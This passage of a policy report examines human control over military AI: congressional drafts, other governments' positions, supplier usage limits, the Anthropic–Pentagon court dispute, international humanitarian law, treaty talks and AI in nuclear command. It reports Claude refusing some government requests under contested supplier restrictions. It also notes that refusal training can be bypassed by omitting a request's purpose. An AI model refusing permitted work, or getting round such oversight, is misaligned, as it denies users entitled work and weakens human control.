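- have fail-safes that enable manual control
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data
- keep records of target-selection data and logic
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The draft would also write the senior review into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo. A separate clause covers nuclear launch, and another sets up a repository for incidents. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

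The draft essentially bans applying lethal force with AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The ban depends on a phrase the Pentagon has never defined. The list of required features helps, because an inspector can more easily check whether a system has a stop control than whether its operator used enough judgment.

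If an enemy jams a drone's radio link, both the person supervising its software and the pilot who could fly it manually lose contact with it. A fail-safe that hands control back to a person therefore fails when the operator most wants it. The drone can still return to base, land or stop attacking, and the law would be clearer if it named those responses.

For tools that rank targets, the most useful records would be those of the selection logic. An investigator could recompute every score if the tool used a fixed formula. For a language model, the record could include the input, the output and the model's version, but the model's explanation of its ranking may not describe how it reached that ranking.

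Some of the committee's language comes from a bill by U.S. Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The bill covers any autonomous weapon "or artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates, which would include a ranking tool. But its design requirements apply only as far as practicable, and it requires supervision, termination and fail-safes only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a munition without a radio link and then argue that a means of termination is inappropriate for that design. The bill also requires independent certification only for weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision, so a ranking tool would be exempt from its strictest check.

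Kelly's bill would also require operators to be tested regularly on identifying targets and assessing threats by hand, so that they could still work when the software failed. Those skills would help them notice wrong recommendations.

As of early December 2026, none of this is law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the act on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The human-control framework above is the Senate committee's, and the House would have to accept it. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate at times more rigid. This is a weak reason to expect negotiators to soften the text.

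A Senate motion to start debate on the bill, which needed 60 votes, failed by 50 to 46 in July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint version, with Democrats about to take over both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine expected the act to be settled at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that work on the joint version was still under way later that month, so there is no final text to compare with the Senate's. If Congress does not pass the act before its new members take their seats in January 2027, the new Congress will need a new bill.

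### What other governments have written down

British policy covers targeting tools more clearly than the American directive does. The UK Ministry of Defence's principles apply to all of its AI, so they cover a ranking tool whether or not it is part of a weapon. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, sets out how staff must apply the principles throughout a system's life. The ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, does not rule out AI in weapons, but it opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as vague as the American directive's "appropriate levels".

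NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021, including lawfulness, traceability and clear human responsibility. The principles apply beyond weapons, so they cover the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025. They do not assign particular functions to people or to software, and each member decides what its own forces may use.

China and Russia have published much narrower definitions, mostly in papers for United Nations talks. A Chinese paper from 2018 lists five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, work with no human intervention at any stage, cannot be stopped, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, adding an off switch is enough to exclude it. A 2021 Chinese paper also calls for weapons to stay under human control, but neither paper sets limits on software that recommends targets.

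Russia has defined autonomous weapons as fully autonomous unmanned systems, other than munitions, that carry out missions without any involvement by an operator. Read literally, this definition excludes loitering munitions. Russia accepts that people should keep control of weapons but insists that each state may choose the form of that control.

Israel has said at the same talks that human judgment should always be part of using such weapons. Its most relevant rule for targeting software requires analysts to examine each target independently, and its military cited that rule when it answered the allegations about Lavender. The rule covers the check between a machine's recommendation and a strike, which the American definition leaves open. But outsiders know the rule from the military's public statements and cannot compare the wording of the order with what officers did.

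| | Main public standard | Covers a ranking tool outside a weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Probably not under the directive; general AI principles apply |
| United Kingdom | Context-appropriate human involvement | Yes |
| NATO | Six principles of responsible use | Yes, in general terms |
| China | Human control; a narrow class of unacceptable weapons | No specific limit |
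| Russia | Human control in a form each state chooses | No specific limit |
| Israel | Independent examination of each target by an analyst | Yes, according to the military |

None of these governments bans software from ranking targets for a person to approve. They differ mainly on whether that ranking needs rules.

### What suppliers permit

An AI developer can restrict how customers use its models through its usage policy and through separately negotiated contracts. Anthropic's general policy forbids using Claude to design or produce weapons, and since 2024 the company has granted exceptions to selected government agencies for work such as analysing foreign intelligence. OpenAI removed a blanket ban on military use from its policy in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. A negotiated government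 contract can replace these general terms.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over a negotiated contract. Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept "all lawful uses" of their models, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's opinion article *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

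Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons was stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons that pass the senior review, but it added little to the rules on ranking targets. Claude reportedly helped prioritise targets in Maven, which was compatible with the limit as long as a person ordered each strike, because the weapons were then not fully autonomous. The two sides disagreed about software that acts without a person, but neither objected to software that influences what a person decides.

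OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. According to the extract OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction may add little to the Pentagon's existing rules, although it sounds close to Anthropic's limit. The directive requires human judgment, which Sayler distinguishes from manual control, and it allows a weapon to choose its own targets after review. The restriction's effect could also change if the Pentagon rewrote the directive.

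OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety controls and with cleared staff involved. A cloud-only model cannot run inside a missile that must work without a communications link, but it could still send targets to the missile before launch.

### The Anthropic dispute in court

Hegseth announced in late February 2026 that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and issued the formal decision on 3 March. Anthropic sued, and two federal courts have reached opposite results under different laws.

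In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled one designation unlawful in August. The law in that case focuses on adversaries who might sabotage or subvert government systems, as PJ Media explains. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. That decision depended on a broader law, which covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of a technology.

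The majority accepted that Anthropic may have had noble intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had acknowledged building restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that the company might also restrict functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

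Under the ruling, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. The rest of the federal government may still buy it.

The September ruling stands for now, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major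 cases since 2018.

### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders need to know what their tools will do. PJ Media reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. If a model refuses one request in a hundred and a planning task takes 50 requests, the chance of at least one refusal is about 40 per cent. A staff can work around a refusal in peacetime but may not have time during an attack.

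Another argument, about authority, is that voters can remove a government and Congress can cut its budget, but neither can remove the head of a software company. If each supplier chose which lawful operations to support, the limits on American forces would vary with the model they were using.

Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. A company that has tested its model may know better than the customer where it fails, and a manufacturer that refuses to certify an engine above a certain altitude is not taking over command. "Lawful" is also a weak standard because the law contains so little about AI. The Pentagon could relax the directive at any time, and uses it had forbidden would then be lawful under the contract.

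Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic in a court filing on 20 October. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a supply-chain designation. They also argued that the Pentagon had made its decision before finding reasons for it. A think tank aligned with President Trump backed the Pentagon, pointing the court to Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier AI poses (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

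Both sides have a point, and fixing the limits before the contract begins would remove much of the conflict. A commander can plan around a tool that never selects targets without a person, just as commanders plan around an aircraft that cannot fly in ice. It is much harder to plan around a model that refuses unpredictably or a supplier that changes the rules during a war. A good contract would list the excluded functions, require tests for refusals on realistic tasks before delivery, and forbid changes without notice. If the Pentagon could not accept the exclusions, it could buy another model. That seems more proportionate than a designation that also affects other contractors, though the appeals court held that the law allows such a designation.

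### Could a supplier detect a breach?

A supplier would struggle to detect the use of its model in a fully autonomous weapon. For example, a user might ask the model to rank the vehicles in a picture by threat. The model is supporting a decision if an analyst studies the answer, but it has become part of an autonomous weapon if a program passes the first item to a munition. The request and the answer are the same in both cases, and the difference lies in equipment that the supplier does not see.

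This problem is worse on classified networks, because the supplier's ordinary staff cannot read the logs and users may reach the model through another company's platform. Staff with security clearances could read the logs, and might notice requests arriving at night every two seconds in a fixed format. That pattern would show that a program was sending the requests, but plenty of harmless software also sends requests this way.

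Surveillance leaves more evidence in the requests themselves. Thousands of queries about named Americans would look suspicious even to someone who never learned how the answers were used.

The supplier can enforce some limits by training the model to refuse requests that reveal a prohibited purpose, but an operator can get round this by leaving the purpose out. The appeals court's majority also counted this method against Anthropic, relying on the restrictions built into Claude. A written promise by the customer carries less legal risk for the supplier, but the supplier has to trust the customer to keep it.

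A better check would apply when the software sends a target to a weapon. The contract could require the program connecting the two to reject any target that a named officer has not approved, and to keep a record that an auditor with a security clearance can inspect. The auditor could then count strikes made without approval and see how long each approval took. The military would have to agree to this, and a supplier has little leverage if the Pentagon can switch to a competitor that asks for less.

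## What does international law require, and what have states agreed?

No treaty lists the functions that AI may perform in war. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs attacks whether or not software helped plan them. States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument but did not settle whether it will be binding.

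### Duties in an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, contains the fullest version of the rules. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, but most lawyers hold that its core rules bind every state as customary law.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one.
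- **Proportionality.** Nobody may launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions.** "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

Because the duty of precaution covers planners as well as the commander, it reaches back to work done long before anyone fires. Software in any of the four roles can contribute to a breach:

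| Role of the software | What could go wrong at the bridge | Duty at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Relays | A report that buses have joined the column waits in a queue until after the strike | Precautions |
| Originates | A classifier labels civilian lorries as armoured vehicles | Distinction |
| Selects | A planning program leaves out the option of waiting until the buses have passed | Precautions |
| Authorises | A munition attacks although nobody has weighed the harm to the passengers | Proportionality |

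The commander has not necessarily broken the law in these cases, because lawyers judge a decision by the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who never saw the report about the buses because a filter hid it may therefore be excused. The state is harder to excuse, since feasible precautions arguably include running a network that delivers such reports in time.

According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, the CCW talks seemed close to consensus that the law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines. An officer who relied on a faulty classifier may therefore have broken the law, as may the state that fielded it, but the classifier itself has not.

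### May a machine make these judgements?

Many lawyers and campaigners conclude that a machine may inform these judgements but cannot make them. The argument is strongest for proportionality. Suppose a program estimates that striking the column now would kill four civilians, and that waiting 20 minutes would reduce this to one but give the column a 30 per cent chance of escaping. Its estimates may well be better than a tired officer's. But whether four deaths are excessive depends on how much tomorrow's crossing matters and whether the brigade could cross elsewhere, and there is no agreed number of civilian deaths that a given military advantage justifies. If a programmer set a limit of five deaths per strike, whoever approved that limit would have made the judgement without knowing the target.

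The argument is weaker if it rests only on the fact that the law binds people, because a person can be responsible for a judgement without making it afresh for every attack. For example, a captain who switches on a ship's automatic missile defence is responsible for its use without judging each interception. Few people consider this unlawful, since shooting down missiles over open sea endangers few civilians. Distinction also depends partly on recognising objects, which engineers can test. If software mistook fewer lorries for tanks than soldiers did, the duty to take every feasible precaution could favour using it.

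It is safe to judge a target lawful in advance only if the facts stay the same until the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, gives an example in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A civilian bus carrying troops is a lawful target, but it may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank is a military objective by nature and is much less likely to change status, although its crew can still surrender.

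The argument is therefore easier to defend in a narrower form, which requires a person to make the proportionality judgement either for one attack or for a class of attacks limited enough that the judgement will still hold when the weapon fires. A munition that searches for tanks on an empty road for an hour could meet this requirement, but one that searches for lorries for a week could not.

### Does a ranking tool or a message filter need a weapons review?

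Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States conduct their own reviews, and few publish them. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign coalition, stresses that these reviews are already a legal obligation. But states that have not joined the protocol, such as Türkiye, do not accept Article 36 as binding on them.

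One can reasonably argue that a ranking tool needs no weapons review. Like a map or a radio, it injures nobody, and nobody reviews those as weapons. Staff can use the same tool to plan a lawful or an unlawful strike, and lawyers can examine the strike itself.

The case for a review is that the tool may be part of a "method" of warfare. If a headquarters routinely strikes whatever the tool scores above 0.9, the tool and that procedure together are plausibly a method. A review of the missile alone would show that it hits what the crew aims at, but would not reveal that the tool keeps sending crews after the wrong people. Unlike a bad strike caused by one officer's mistake, an error caused by a defect in the tool recurs wherever staff use it.

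Cyber weapons raise similar problems because they are also software that developers may change after approval. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* uses experience with cyber weapons to help determine which AI tools deserve scrutiny and when a tool that keeps learning needs a new review.

As with the Pentagon's rules, whether a tool needs review should depend on how directly its output leads to an attack. A tool whose scores normally determine which targets a crew strikes should be reviewed together with the weapon and the procedure, while a filter that sorts supply requests should not. A filter that controls whether planners see reports of civilians near a target is hard to call a method of warfare, but its errors could prevent planners from taking the precautions the law requires. Even if Article 36 does not apply, an officer who relies on an untested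 tool will struggle to show that they did everything feasible to verify the target.

### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2017. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles. The United States helped draft them, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US Army's academy. In 2023 the convention's members asked the group to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty, a declaration or something else.

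The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the elements at a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in a transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*:

- a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems
- an affirmation that the law of armed conflict applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations
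- a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with that law, and a specification of how people exercise them
- measures to reduce risks throughout a system's life, so that people can understand its use and likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, the description covers one or more weapons working together that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Two drones could therefore count as one system if one finds a target and the other attacks it.

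Before the group adopted the description, In den Bosch put two points of interpretation on the record. First, he said, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the description by stating that its missile's main purpose is something else. Second, for weapons sent against a "specific group of targets", a particular formation that the attackers have identified counts as such a group, but a general class of targets does not. This second reading, recorded in the United Nations transcript, matches the Pentagon's directive.

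The wording on the human role took longer. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), an earlier draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the last day, delegates were referring to "control and human judgment". Türkiye recorded its view that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission limits a person had authorised beforehand. On that reading, the captain's missile defence would comply, and the tank-hunting munition probably would too.

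Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Türkiye's statement does not contradict this, but it shows that the agreed phrase leaves much undecided. Under it, one government could require a person to approve each target, while another could require only that a commander set the area and time limit.

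The text lost several provisions in the final week. In den Bosch dropped a paragraph on the manufacture of autonomous weapons. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others also insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons.

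Removing those four technical terms was probably the most serious loss for anyone who has to check a system. An engineer can test whether a weapon behaves the same way twice, or whether its records show why it chose a target, but testing whether people "can understand" its effects is harder. According to an article from the Lieber Institute, the report does little more than restate existing law. The agreed description is still useful because states that disagree about the rules now have a common account of what the rules would cover.

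### Two more years of talks

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 16–20 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules before the conference opened, but the proposal failed. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

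The expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. The Turkish news outlet Anews reports that the group is to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take. A binding protocol remains possible, but the CCW works by consensus, so any government can block one.

Support for a treaty is much wider than the outcome suggests. In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution that 163 states supported, according to the Red Cross. Anews quotes the Red Cross as calling the resolution a demand to negotiate an instrument. The committee's 2025 resolution, which had 156 votes in favour, was more cautious. In it, the committee asked the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

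Such resolutions do not bind states. Supporters could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, but a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Supporters of a landmine ban took a similar route in the 1990s, when they negotiated a treaty outside the CCW. Most states joined, but the United States and Russia did not.

### Is existing law enough?

The United States and Russia both say existing international law is sufficient. The United States holds that the law already applies in full and that people cannot delegate responsibility for obeying it to machines. If existing law is enough, a new treaty would mainly take away weapons that commanders could have used lawfully.

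Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for preventive bans, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. This second claim is plausible for some weapons, such as a munition that calls off its attack when it cannot confirm its target, but Russia offered the meeting no evidence for it. Russia also still wants each state to choose its own form of human control, which makes a requirement for human control very easy to meet.

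States that want a treaty worry about that freedom. Austria warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Others see a gap in accountability because the law binds states and people but not machines, as In den Bosch told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International urged states to act before these weapons become entrenched in military practice.

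The Red Cross wants two rules that existing law does not contain: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a requirement that all other autonomous weapons target only objects that are military objectives by nature. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that target people would not seriously endanger civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups. Although the draft elements lacked both rules, in August the Red Cross considered them a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

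The proposed ban on targeting people has an advantage over existing law because officials could apply it before an attack. Shooting a surrendering soldier is already a crime, but investigators learn about it afterwards and may struggle to prove that anyone intended it. An inspector with access to a weapon could check whether its target profiles include people. But if a software update could add people the next day, inspectors would need continuing access to the weapon's software, which states are unlikely to grant.

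### The steps that the treaty talks leave out

The agreed description covers only systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, whatever legal form the instrument takes. A system falls outside the description if a person approves each strike, just as it would fall outside the Pentagon's senior review. The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap*, an opinion article on the 2026 war with Iran, argues that the relevant question is whether human approval amounts to meaningful control when an algorithm has produced the recommendation.

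The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support systems and intelligence tools as well as weapons. States that endorse it agree, among other things, to take steps such as legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, keep methods auditable, test systems throughout their lives and train staff to guard against automation bias. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

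| Step at the bridge | CCW elements | 2023 declaration |
|---|---|---|
| AI chooses which road the drone watches | Not covered | Covered |
| A classifier labels vehicles for an analyst | Not covered | Covered |
| A learned ranking decides which reports staff read first | Not covered | Covered |
| A planning program offers three strikes out of thirty | Not covered | Covered |
| A munition finds and attacks any tank of a given model | Covered | Covered |

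There are good reasons to keep the treaty talks narrow. States needed three years and 30 days of formal meetings to agree on elements for a fairly small class of weapons, and a text that also covered maps and message queues might never have reached consensus. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply to the earlier steps, but states have agreed on little guidance about how those duties apply to software. Military AI beyond weapons was a topic at a lunchtime side event during the September session, according to the UN disarmament office, UNODA. The new mandate also allows for "other possible measures", which could in principle include guidance on decision support systems if no state objects.

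## Which functions may AI perform in nuclear command, control and communications?

The United States, Britain, France and China have all publicly promised that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. No treaty contains such a promise, and the promises differ in what else they cover. Some would still allow software to assess whether an attack is under way, select the targets and transmit the order, as long as a leader approves the strike before the order is sent.

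### How far each commitment reaches

France, Britain and the United States made the widest promise in a joint working paper submitted to the United Nations in 2022. They committed to keeping people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. If anything, this makes the promise broader, because it applies to a fixed rule from the 1980s as much as to a trained classifier.

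The word "informing" extends the 2022 promise to both warning and communications, covering each step of the American warning chain from the satellite's first report to the conference call that reaches the President. The commander who assesses warnings would break the promise by letting a classifier make the judgement and send it straight to the President, even if the President still decided what to do. A promise that covered only the decision to launch would allow this. "Executing" covers the steps from the President down to the crews, so it probably applies to General Neuman's proposal that AI choose the path of a nuclear order.

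A lot then depends on which actions are "critical", and the three governments can decide that for themselves. Few officers would have called a message-formatting multiplexer critical before one caused the false alarm of June 1980.

The US State Department included almost the same wording in the original draft of the 2023 Political Declaration, as a best practice for all governments. According to Shanahan, the final version leaves it out and does not mention nuclear weapons. The omission may have made the declaration easier to sign, but the 50 or more states that endorsed it made no specific promise about nuclear command.

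Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement included China, which had not joined the 2022 paper, but its wording is much narrower than the paper's. It would arguably allow a president to read a machine's assessment and approve its recommended strike 30 seconds later.

A month later, in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The policy covers how weapons function, "the validation of communications from command authorities", and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

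Nuclear communications include validation, in which a crew that receives a launch order checks that it is genuine. Software that validates orders does not decide whether to launch, so the Biden–Xi wording does not cover it, but an error could lead the crew to obey a forged order or ignore a real one. Under Section 1638, AI may check orders as long as it does not make the check less trustworthy.

"Positive" human action means that a person must do something, such as turn a key. A system that launched unless an officer objected within a minute would have a human on the loop but would not meet this standard. The section is a statement of policy that sets no penalty and appoints no inspector. In it, Congress also welcomed AI as a way to protect early-warning networks and make planning more efficient.

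The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft would prohibit AI and autonomy in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties had sought this ban in 2023. In a separate bill, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a wider ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which the draft leaves out.

Her bill would cover work that staff finish long before a crisis. Planners match weapons to targets, and a president in a hurry chooses from the options they have prepared. If software did the matching, it would select the targets, even though the president alone would still decide whether to launch. Neither proposal is law. The House narrowly passed its version of the defence act in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next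 Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

| Commitment | Judging a warning | Choosing targets | Checking and carrying the order | Deciding to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and French paper, 2022 | Covered | Covered if "critical" | Covered | Covered |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Assumes that the President decides |
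| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

### Why Britain and France voted against their own words

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, so it covers radars and radio links as well as the launch decision. It does not define oversight, so a government could claim that one officer watching a screen is enough.

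The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This is a much weaker standard, because a program that recommends a strike when an officer asks for options has not autonomously initiated the decision.

The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The opponents were six states with nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) and Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore institute, reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the text or abstained, so China must have abstained.

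Britain and France therefore voted against a text that quotes their own 2022 promise. Neither opposed a broader resolution on military AI that passed by 167 to 5 the same day, so a general dislike of rules on military AI does not explain their vote. The United States and Russia opposed both texts. The US delegation objected that the broader one was part of a global regime meant to impose "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Britain and France may have disliked the disarmament framing of the nuclear text, which opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A vote against that text is poor evidence that a government wants to automate any part of nuclear command.

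The resolution attributes the 2022 wording to France and Britain but not to the United States, which also signed it. Later US statements have been narrower, and it is unclear whether the present administration considers itself bound by the phrase "informing and executing".

RSIS sees this non-binding resolution mainly as a platform for further talks. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, is more doubtful, citing rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. That divide was clear a year later at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. ETV Bharat reported that 75 states called for full human control of nuclear weapons and warned against AI in nuclear command systems, while all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

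### The five functions

The five US nuclear command functions help show what these texts leave open. In the table, "ruled out" means that at least one government has publicly excluded the use. Governments have published so little that the line between accepted and disputed uses is a matter of judgement.

| Function | Accepted | Disputed | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Scheduling maintenance; modelling how stored weapons would perform | Software that affects whether a weapon works | AI that weakens a weapon's safeguards |
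| Planning | Faster staff work; estimating civilian harm | Matching nuclear weapons to targets | Nothing specific |
| Situation monitoring | Protecting warning networks; sorting sensor data for staff to check | Judging whether an attack is under way; summarising intelligence for leaders | Removing people from critical steps |
| Decision-making | Connecting the people who confer; showing the time left | Proposing or ranking options | Deciding to launch |
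| Force direction | Keeping links working | Choosing an order's path; checking that it is genuine | Launching without a positive human action |

Situation monitoring is the hardest function to settle, because better software could make everyone safer. A warning system that mistook fewer clouds and satellites for missiles would cause fewer false alarms, and one that recognised a real attack sooner would give leaders more time. But designers would have to train a classifier on simulations and missile tests, because they have no real nuclear attacks to train it on. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) quotes two scholars who favour AI in many nuclear tasks but still want a human in the loop for both "targeting and employment". The two scholars' position is closer to Gillibrand's bill than to the Senate committee's draft.

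Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that no evidence showed that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with other American statements from that year. General Neuman proposed exactly such a use, though a general's proposal does not amount to a funded programme. Shanahan also quotes General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, telling senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Cotton added that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". If his statements are taken at face value, the United States does intend to use AI for functions in the decision-making row, short of the decision itself.

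### What the other nuclear powers say and do

Britain and France have made the broadest promise but have not said publicly which steps they consider critical. Both keep missile submarines at sea at all times, so they have less need than most nuclear states to react within minutes. Each British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each submarine, who opens it only if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter delegates a decision in advance, but people write, read and act on it.

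China's public promise in the Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that warn of an attack. Pentagon reports on China's armed forces describe a move towards launching on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. This change makes the omission more important, because a leader who launches on warning has to rely almost entirely on the warning system.

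India's published 2003 doctrine lets only its civilian political leaders authorize nuclear retaliation. It predates current AI and does not address who or what may inform those leaders. India was not a party to the 2022 paper or the Biden–Xi statement.

Russia, which was not a party to either text, has the best-known record of automating part of nuclear command. A commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that the automated system, called Perimeter, was still in service. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could take days to reach its target. A promise about the decision to launch would not cover what such a weapon's software does after launch.

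### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. The system needed people to act at both the start and the end of its operation, although it is often described as a doomsday machine.

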